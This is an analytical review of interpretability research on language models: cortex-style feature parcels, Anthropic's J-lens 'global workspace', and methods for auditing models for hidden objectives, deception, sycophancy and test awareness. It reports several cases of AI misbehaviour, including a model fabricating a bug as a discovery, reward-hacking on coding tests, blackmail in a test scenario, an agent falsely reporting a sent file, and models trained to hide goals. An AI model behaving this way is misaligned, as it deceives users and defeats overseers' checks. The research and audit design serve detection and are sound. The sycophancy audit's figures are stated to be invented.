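In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) modelled their analysis on maps of the human cortex. They recorded SAE features while language models processed data sets meant to test different capabilities, then grouped features that responded to similar tasks. They called the groups parcels, the term neuroscientists use for divisions of the cortex. Most of their results come from Gemma2-2B, for which they chose 270 parcels because that number gave the best combined score for the clustering and the descriptions. They gave the parcels names such as "contradiction analysis" and "key-concept retrieval", linked them to broader capabilities, and arranged the capabilities in four levels: perception, representation, abstraction and application.

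Sun and colleagues showed directly that some features respond to the same tasks. To show that the parcels are coherent, they compared the texts that activated each parcel most strongly. The average similarity was 0.638 within a parcel and 0.433 between parcels, but using only the strongest examples can make a mixed group look uniform. A better test used the written descriptions of the parcels to predict which new examples would activate a parcel more. These predictions were more accurate than those from random groups of features, from neurons and from keywords alone, so the descriptions capture more than particular words.

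The interventions also give the names some support. Changing a parcel's activity tended to shift the model's output in the direction its name suggests. Suppressing the parcels linked to a capability lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated parcels did. However, Sun and colleagues had chosen the links partly by the parcels' activity and the effects of interventions, so these tests are convincing only to the extent that they used new data.

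Reverse inference requires a parcel to be selective, and a significant difference between averages doesn't guarantee that. When Sun and colleagues compared parcels linked to a capability with unrelated ones, the linked parcels were more active on average, with t-values of 2.75 to 4.02 over 46 pairs. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, the linked parcel was more active in only about 66 to 72 percent of pairs. Comparing the same parcel's activity across capabilities is closer to what reverse inference requires. That comparison gave t-values of 5.43 to 8.82 over 41 pairs, so by the same estimate the parcel was more active for its linked capability in about 80 to 92 percent of pairs. The links therefore seem real, but a parcel can also be active for many other capabilities.

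A name like "contradiction analysis" also implies that the parcel carries out a procedure, but the evidence is mostly about which texts activate it. The parcel's description mentions words such as "not", which appear in many texts that contain no contradiction. A stricter test would include contradictions without negation, such as "The door is open" followed by "The door is shut", and negation without contradiction.

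Some of the broader labels don't describe processes. Sun and colleagues define "robustness" as a model's ability to remain reliable when its inputs change or someone attacks it. That is a property of the model's performance over many inputs, so activity at one moment can't show that robustness is occurring. This is a version of Poldrack's complaint about broad categories.

The four levels have less support than the parcels. In one test, descriptions of parcels matched the description of their own level more closely than those of most other levels, but this compares one set of labels with another. In a second test, Sun and colleagues trained Pythia models on artificial tasks and found that practice at retrieving facts improved two-step reasoning. This suggests that some skills build on others, but it doesn't show that parcels labelled "perception" or "representation" supply information to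 those labelled "abstraction".

Sun and colleagues also report that hallucination, bias, failure to refuse and sycophancy each disrupt the parcels differently. To use one of these patterns to detect a failure, a developer would have to know how often it appears in normal answers, as with the deception probe.

### Anthropic's global workspace

Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed, holds that the brain consists of specialised processors that mostly work separately and unconsciously. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where many processors can read it. People can then report that information and reason with it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), researchers at Anthropic describe a similar structure in the residual stream of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

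They began by looking for what the model was ready to say. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change at layer k and token t affects the final layer at that token and later ones. It averages the Jacobians over tokens and 1,000 prompts:

J_k = average of ∂h_(final, t′)/∂h_(k, t), for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying the model's output matrix by J_k gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. More activity along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" now or later. The J-space is the set of states that can be built from a small number of these directions, usually up to 25. It accounted for no more than 10 percent of the variance in any layer.

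The interventions tested whether the model also uses these directions for reasoning. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" never mentions a spider, but "spider" ranked highly in the J-lens. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked on 70 percent of 50 two-step questions.

The J-lens selects directions for their effect on words, so a fair comparison needs representations found by another method. The Anthropic researchers therefore averaged activations to find a vector for each concept, then split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside the J-space held only about 6 to 15 percent of the vector's variance.

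| What a successful swap changed | Part inside the J-space | Remainder | Remainder, with the J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item the model said it had thought of | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| The answer to a two-step question | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The J-space also mattered for only some tasks. When the model read a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space changed which language it said the passage was in and which famous author it named for that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The character count that the model uses to break lines appeared in the J-space only when a question required it. Removing the ten most active J-space directions at each token, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected multiple-choice questions or sentiment judgements.

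These experiments support the claim that the model uses these representations, not just that researchers can decode them. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), several outside researchers discuss whether the experiments also support the name "global workspace". Patrick Butlin and three colleagues see strong evidence that the model can report and reason with some representations more easily than others. They are less sure that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what effects it has. Global workspace theory also requires separate modules that all receive the same information, and the Anthropic researchers say they have no evidence of clearly separate modules.

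Some signatures expected of a workspace could also appear in a model without one. Feed-forward layers amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random directions, and the Anthropic researchers interpret this as broadcasting. Butlin and colleagues reply that the J-lens selects directions with large effects on later output, so their broad influence is partly to be expected.

Ignition, a sudden all-or-none response when information enters the brain's workspace, raises a similar problem. The Anthropic researchers replaced the input vector for a country's name with a mixture of two countries' vectors. In early layers, activity changed gradually as the mixture changed, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, it switched sharply from one country to the other. The switch appeared in both the full activations and the J-space, developing somewhat sooner in the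 J-space. The researchers cite earlier work that found sharp boundaries in the middle layers of language models. If models commonly settle on one interpretation there, a sharp switch is likely with or without a workspace, so its Bayes factor in favor of a workspace is low.

The strongest argument for the label is that it led to new experiments. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop global workspace theory, proposed tests that neuroscientists use on people. One of these inspired an experiment in which the model read a passage that implied a concept, such as France, and then had to either name the concept or avoid naming it. Removing the concept from early J-space layers barely affected naming, but made the model fail to avoid it about five times as often. In a preliminary experiment, removing the J-space made the model worse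 at linking the first and last words of a sequence only when other words came between them. Dehaene and Naccache also list differences from the brain. A single pass through the model has no recurrent loops, and the J-space has no units of its own.

A simpler account, that models have a "working memory" for intermediate results, explains many of the same findings. Neel Nanda, who leads a language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, accepts that models have such a memory but takes no strong position on the comparison with a global workspace. Under both accounts, replacing "spider" with "ant" should change the answer, so the swap can't be used to choose between them. Henson's forward inference would need a case where the accounts predict different results, perhaps over whether one idea prevents another from entering the workspace. The evidence on that is mixed. The J-space held only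 about six unrelated words from a list at once, and one or two in any single layer, but the model could keep two simple concepts active together.

Nanda and two collaborators reproduced some of the findings in Qwen 3.6 27B. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so those results don't show that the model used the intermediate step. In Claude, by contrast, swaps of the intermediate step took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed in Qwen, possibly because the experimenters made mistakes or because the model is weaker.

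The word "workspace" can also have a much narrower meaning that goes little beyond what the experimenter measured and changed. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) uses it for activity in small transformers that is nearly perpendicular to the directions the output layer reads. A 10-degree rotation towards those directions, applied to the vectors that attention mixes, did 64 times as much damage as a random rotation of the same size. Without mixing between tokens, the two rotations did almost equal damage. Oskin concludes that the arrangement protects the model's prediction while attention combines information from different tokens.

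Anthropic's label also suggests consciousness, since global workspace theory says information becomes conscious by entering the workspace. The Anthropic researchers limit their claim to what the model can report and use, and take no position on subjective experience. Butlin and colleagues call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness that interpretability research has found in language models, but remain highly uncertain about subjective experience. One reason for their uncertainty resembles Poldrack's argument. Neuroscientists developed the theory by comparing conscious and unconscious states in people, and that comparison can't show whether consciousness also requires something both states share, such as a living brain.

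### The word "fake" in the J-lens

The J-lens attaches words to activity, which makes it easy to reverse-infer a mental state from each word. "Fake" ranked highly when Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. It also ranked highly when Opus 4.5 read search results that an auditor had fabricated, and when Sonnet 4.5 read an artificial scenario designed to tempt it into blackmail. The model was deceiving someone in the first case, but in the others it was reading material that someone else had invented. The word identifies the topic, but an auditor would need the transcript to tell who was deceiving whom.

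Models trained to misbehave show the same ambiguity. The Anthropic researchers examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When it began to answer ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" ranked highly, but they were almost absent in a comparison model. The words were already prominent after the model had trained on documents describing such cheating, before reinforcement learning on coding tasks. They became more prominent after reinforcement learning and less prominent after safety training. They may therefore reflect both a subject the model had learned about and a tendency to cheat.

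In the blackmail scenario, the researchers tested the label by removing directions for "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and similar words. The share of replies in which Sonnet 4.5 called the situation a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. This suggests that recognising the test had helped prevent blackmail. Nanda objects that removing these directions also makes the model less likely to write those words, and what it writes affects what it does next. He still expects a real effect, because the unmodified model never attempted blackmail even when it didn't mention a test.

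Nanda expects the J-lens to be most useful for suggesting hypotheses, and to produce many false positives. He would like more data on how often they occur. An auditor needs both that rate and the base rate of deception to work out how likely deception is when "fake" appears.

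## What carries over to alignment auditing

An auditor often begins without knowing what to look for. A model might flatter its users, favour its developer or deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities. Once the auditor suspects a particular tendency, they need to find out when it appears, what drives it and how often it will matter in use. Developers can learn a lot from a model's actions and written reasoning, but the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This makes activations more valuable as evidence, but they aren't tamper-proof. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* that models can partly report and control them.

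### Searching for a planted objective

Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary model's tendencies, so researchers test auditing methods on models they have deliberately trained to have a particular tendency. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes one example, an "auditing game" that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model (a system that scores answers during training) and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, then investigated the model with behavioural tests, interpretability tools such as SAEs, and searches of the training data.

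*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. Because the successful teams could search that data as well as use other tools, the result doesn't show how much SAEs contributed. It also provides little evidence about audits by outsiders, who may not have the training data.

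Four teams are too few to compare tools, and no team can repeat the game once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B as its targets. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They trained in the behaviours using either conversations that demonstrated them or invented documents that described them. They then trained the models not to confess, using either examples of evasive answers alone or a method called KTO, which also penalises confessions.

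The agent could always chat with the target, and in most tests it had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs.

The three best tools did not use activations. One makes the target continue raw text outside the chat format, another makes it write the user's next message, and a third forces the opening words of its answer. When a helper model supplied varied prompts for these tools, they succeeded 58.0, 53.2 and 51.6 percent of the time, respectively. Without the helper, they did no better than chat.

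The five activation tools were SAEs, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Change in success compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Evasive answers | +6.7 points |
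| Conversations | Evasive answers | About +1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

SAEs and the logit lens helped little with any type of target. Steering towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3 percent, partly because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise reports that activation oracles have not clearly helped auditing agents.

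These results are weaker evidence against reading activations than they seem. The most successful tool, text completion with a helper, found 86.6 percent of the behaviours planted with documents when the models had trained only on evasive answers. It probably did well because it made the models write text like their training documents. If a tendency arose by accident, the model might have no such text to reproduce.

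The SAEs, logit lens and oracles also read activations from only 50 generic prompts. Such prompts may never trigger one of the planted behaviours, which was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. None of the activation tools helped the agent find it. A neuroscientist who recorded an animal only at rest would have the same difficulty explaining how it makes decisions.

SAEs helped in some cases. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose features pointed to AI governance. It found this in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 of 16 with each of two of the tools with a helper. In other cases the agent failed to use the evidence. For a model that cheated on coding tests, an SAE produced features about the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general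 questions about puzzles and code.

All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and the agent wasn't penalised for wrong guesses. The success rates therefore don't measure how often such an agent would flag a harmless model.

### Predicting decisions from a hidden rule

A tool can seem to reveal something about a model's internals when it has only prompted the model to explain itself. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by varying how honestly their models explained their decisions. They trained 720 small models to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed attributes. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the attributes. Some models learned to explain the true rule, some to give a false explanation based on other attributes, and some learned no explanation.

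An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without further information, and predicted the rest. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Further information | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
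| Logit lens | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

Only gradients and a related method, relevance patching, consistently helped. Gradients measure how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change after a small change to each attribute. The advantage of both methods was modest, since a simple program that searched for rules consistent with the ten decisions scored 76.3 to 78.5 percent without access to the model's internals. But the program was given the form of the rule, which an auditor normally wouldn't know.

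Zhong and colleagues then examined why the other tools failed by splitting up the variance in each tool's scores, much as dPCA does with neural activity. For the logit lens, which attribute was being scored explained 47 percent of the variance, and whether the rule used that attribute explained only another 2 percent. For relevance patching, these figures were 3 and 56 percent. The logit lens was mostly detecting that the prompt mentioned an attribute, such as the car's colour, whereas relevance patching detected whether that attribute affected the decision.

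The results in the table may understate what the logit lens can do on a model whose general abilities are intact. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) tested 80 of the Pando models and found that learning the hidden rule had damaged their general abilities. Their scores had fallen to 85.7 percent of the original model's for ordinary conversation and to 46.7 percent for how natural their written reasoning looked. Retraining the models on pairs of better and worse answers undid much of the damage, and the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. In a separate set of 19 models, the correlation between the logit lens's success and the models' general knowledge was 0.76.

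Narrow training can also make an audit too easy by leaving obvious traces in the activations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether a tool that helps find planted behaviours will also help with ones that arise naturally.

### Error rates of deception probes

A probe is more useful to an auditor who already suspects something specific, such as deception. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a widely used deception probe in 2025, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each training example pairs a factual statement with an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. A linear classifier learns to predict from the activations which instruction the model received. Its input excludes the last five tokens of the statement, so it cannot rely simply on whether the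 statement is true.

In the original tests, the probe had an AUC above 0.96 on tasks that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance. AUC is the probability that a probe gives a random deceptive example a higher score than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance. Natarajan and colleagues repeated the method with Gemma 2 9B on ten data sets, and the average AUC was 0.689. The AUC was 0.984 on a game in which the model had to convince someone of a falsehood, but 0.518 on deliberate underperformance. On a data set in which the model was pressured to contradict facts it knew, the AUC was 0.374, so honest answers tended to score higher than deceptive ones.

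The wording of the training instructions accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation among 2,000 probes, more than anything else the researchers varied. They wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. Choosing the best of these for each data set raised the average AUC to 0.797, but they used the test results to choose. A single probe chosen on separate examples reached only 0.721.

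Probes trained and tested on the same data set did far better, with an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A score like this can come from wording that all the deceptive examples in a set share, and testing on a new topic doesn't rule this out if the wording follows the same template. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history, but the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template of the lies.

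*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran a more realistic test in which AI agents did everyday tasks in simulated applications. One agent was supposed to forward a return label but could not read the file. It created a text file with the same name, sent that, and told the user it had sent the printable label. A language model judged each agent's reports against the record of what had happened, and the researchers then trained probes to predict these judgments.

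For explicit false claims, the probe's AUC was 0.979. But with the threshold set to flag 1 percent of honest runs, the probe caught only 18.9 percent of the deceptive ones. At 2 percent, it caught 56.8 percent. If 100 of 10,000 runs were deceptive, the 2 percent threshold would flag about 57 of them along with 198 honest runs, so only about 22 percent of the flagged runs would be deceptive. The AUC doesn't show this because it averages over all thresholds, including ones with too many false alarms to be practical.

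Zhang and colleagues ran the transcripts through a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and the probe read that model's activations, not those of the agents that had made the false claims. This is convenient for auditing a model whose activations are unavailable, but it can detect only what the second model picks up from the text, so it would miss an intention that left no trace in the transcript.

### Finding real examples of deception

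To measure a probe's error rates, researchers need examples that they know to be deceptive or honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have suitable examples of strategic deception, in which a model tries to achieve something by creating a false belief.

A learned habit can look like a strategy. In one experiment, training rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically. It might have been planning to fool the monitor, or just have acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some nationalities. A probe for strategic deception should fire in the first case but perhaps not in the second.

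Role-play causes a similar problem. In a scenario from MASK, a widely used honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent who has a reason to lie to the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false answer but added stage directions about its posture and expression, as if it were writing fiction. Prompts can also seem to change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise, so its false claim to be Qwen may not have been a lie.

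Researchers can also take their labels from written reasoning in which a model states an intention to deceive. This works for current models, according to Smith and colleagues, but it labels deception as honest when the model doesn't write down its intention. A probe that does well on these labels might detect only deception that a person could have found by reading the transcript.

### Awareness of being tested

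A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person most likely to write various prompts. The model often named an AI safety researcher for the MASK prompts but seldom did so for prompts from real users. However, the question may have made the model consider whether the prompts were artificial.

Auditors can use internal features to look for test awareness without asking the model. They can then repeat a behavioural test with the suspected representation suppressed, as in the J-lens experiment on blackmail. If bad behaviour increases, the model's good behaviour in the original test may have depended on recognising that it was a test.

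The auditor also needs to suppress random directions of the same size, because any large disturbance can change behaviour. The auditor needs to choose the direction carefully too, because Noël's directions depended so much on the wording of the prompts.

### A worked audit for sycophancy

The following audit is a proposal with invented results. It tests whether a model agrees with users' false opinions, and whether its activations can serve as a warning of this. The closest published experiment is by Yang and colleagues, but the user's opinion was always wrong in their sycophancy prompts. A statement was therefore true exactly when the user called it false, so a direction that seemed to represent truth could have represented the user's opinion with the sign reversed.

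**Crossed prompts.** The auditor collects 400 statements, half of them true, that the model judges correctly when nobody offers an opinion. Each statement appears in two prompts, one where the user believes it and one where the user doesn't.

| Statement | User's opinion | Honest answer | Sycophantic answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True |
| True | False | True | False |
| False | True | False | True |
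| False | False | False | False |

The model replies with A or B, and each prompt has two versions with the meanings of the letters swapped, which separates the answer from the token that expresses it. There are 1,600 prompts, and the user is wrong in 800. Suppose the model gives in on 240 of these, or 30 percent. The auditor can report that finding without using activations. A warning signal from the activations would be useful for questions whose answers the auditor doesn't know.

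The auditor sets aside 100 statements, with all their versions, for testing. For the other 300, the auditor records the residual stream at the last token of each prompt where the user is wrong, and labels each recording by whether the statement is true and whether the model gave in. The auditor weights the four label combinations equally, then uses demixed PCA (dPCA) to find a decoding axis that tracks whether the model gave in but not whether the statement is true, and an encoding axis for the intervention. As in the two-unit example, the two axes may point in different directions.

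The auditor next tests the axis on prompts where the user is right. If honest agreement scores as high as giving in, the axis only detects agreement. The model may also give in more often on obscure facts, so the axis could be measuring uncertainty. To check this, the auditor compares statements on which the model was equally confident before the user gave an opinion.

**Baselines.** The auditor shuffles the "gave in" labels among statements of the same truth value and similar confidence, then repeats the analysis, including the choice of layer. If the real axis beats all 999 shuffled ones, the p-value is 0.001. The auditor also runs the prompts through a network with random weights and tries to predict from its activations when the trained model gave in. If these predictions are as accurate as those from the trained model's activations, the topic or wording of the prompts is enough to explain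 the result.

**Held-out prompts.** The auditor keeps the threshold fixed and tests the axis on 400 prompts made from the 100 reserved statements, with new wordings for the opinions. Suppose the model gives in on 60 of them, and the axis flags 48 of those (80 percent) and 17 of the 340 honest answers (5 percent). A further test might use a different setting, such as a user who insists that faulty code is correct.

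The auditor now intervenes by shifting the activations along the encoding axis, away from giving in. Suppose the model then gives in on 24 of the 200 held-out prompts where the user is wrong, down from 60, while random shifts of the same size make no difference. The auditor also checks the 200 prompts where the user is right. If the model starts to contradict those users, the shift has made it contrary rather than more honest. Even if the shift passes both checks, it could be working through a normally dormant pathway, so the auditor checks that the altered activations, and those in later layers, resemble those from prompts where the model did not give in.

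Suppose 2 percent of the model's replies in ordinary use are sycophantic in this sense. Of 10,000 replies, 200 are sycophantic, and the axis flags 160 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 honest replies. The probability that a flagged reply is sycophantic is therefore 160/650, or about 25 percent.

The 25 percent figure is uncertain. The test produced only 17 false alarms, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 7 percent. The probability would be 35 percent at the lower rate and 19 percent at the higher one. The assumed 2 percent matters just as much. It has to come from a random sample of real conversations that someone has checked by hand, because the auditor chose how often the user would be wrong in the crossed prompts.

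A second test can make the alarms more useful. Suppose the auditor asks each flagged question again without the user's opinion, and the answer changes for 90 percent of sycophantic replies and 5 percent of honest ones. If the two tests make their errors independently, both will flag about 144 sycophantic replies and 25 honest ones, and the probability that a flagged reply is sycophantic rises to 85 percent.

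Sycophancy is relatively easy to audit because the auditor can measure it by comparing answers. Smith and colleagues make the same point when they separate it from strategic deception. Even so, the agent in AuditBench identified deference to users in only 17 of 64 runs when it could only chat with the model. It succeeded in 41 when it could read transcripts from Petri, a tool that tests models in long conversations without reading their activations. If a model conceals a goal, the auditor may have no reliable labels for fitting the axis and no simple second test.

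### Demonstrated and proposed uses

In the table, "demonstrated" means that researchers have used the method for the stated purpose on language models, though not necessarily in a complete audit.

| Method | Use in an audit | Status | Main risk | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dPCA | Separate a suspected tendency from other variables | Proposed | Unlabelled variables or missing combinations | It separates variables in the cortex, and closely related directions work for reading and steering truthfulness in language models |
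| jPCA | Describe how activations change across layers or tokens | Proposed, with little support | Rotations that smooth or random data would also produce | Strong rotations in motor cortex, with a disputed cause |
| LFADS | Summarise activity during a long response | Proposed | A good fit with the wrong mechanism | Accurate predictions from single trials in monkeys |
| Manifold analysis | Measure or steer a graded variable, such as confidence | Proposed | Arcs that PCA produces from gradual change | Interventions on curves for weekdays and line length changed models' output |
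| Crossed prompts | Separate explanations that usually occur together | Demonstrated | Researchers cannot dictate the model's answers | Crossing the wordings exposed unstable directions for test awareness |
| Shuffled labels and random networks | Find out what a result would look like by chance or without training | Demonstrated | A control that leaves out the real confound | Shuffling undercut a reported rotation for sycophancy |
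| Held-out prompts | Estimate errors in new settings | Demonstrated | Test prompts that share a template with the training prompts | A deception probe's average AUC was only 0.689 across ten data sets |
| Interventions | Test whether the model uses a representation | Demonstrated | Unnatural states and backup components | Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed an answer from 8 to 6 |
| Base rates | Turn an alarm into a probability | Proposed | Nobody knows how common deception is in use | Measured error rates imply mostly false alarms if deception is rare |
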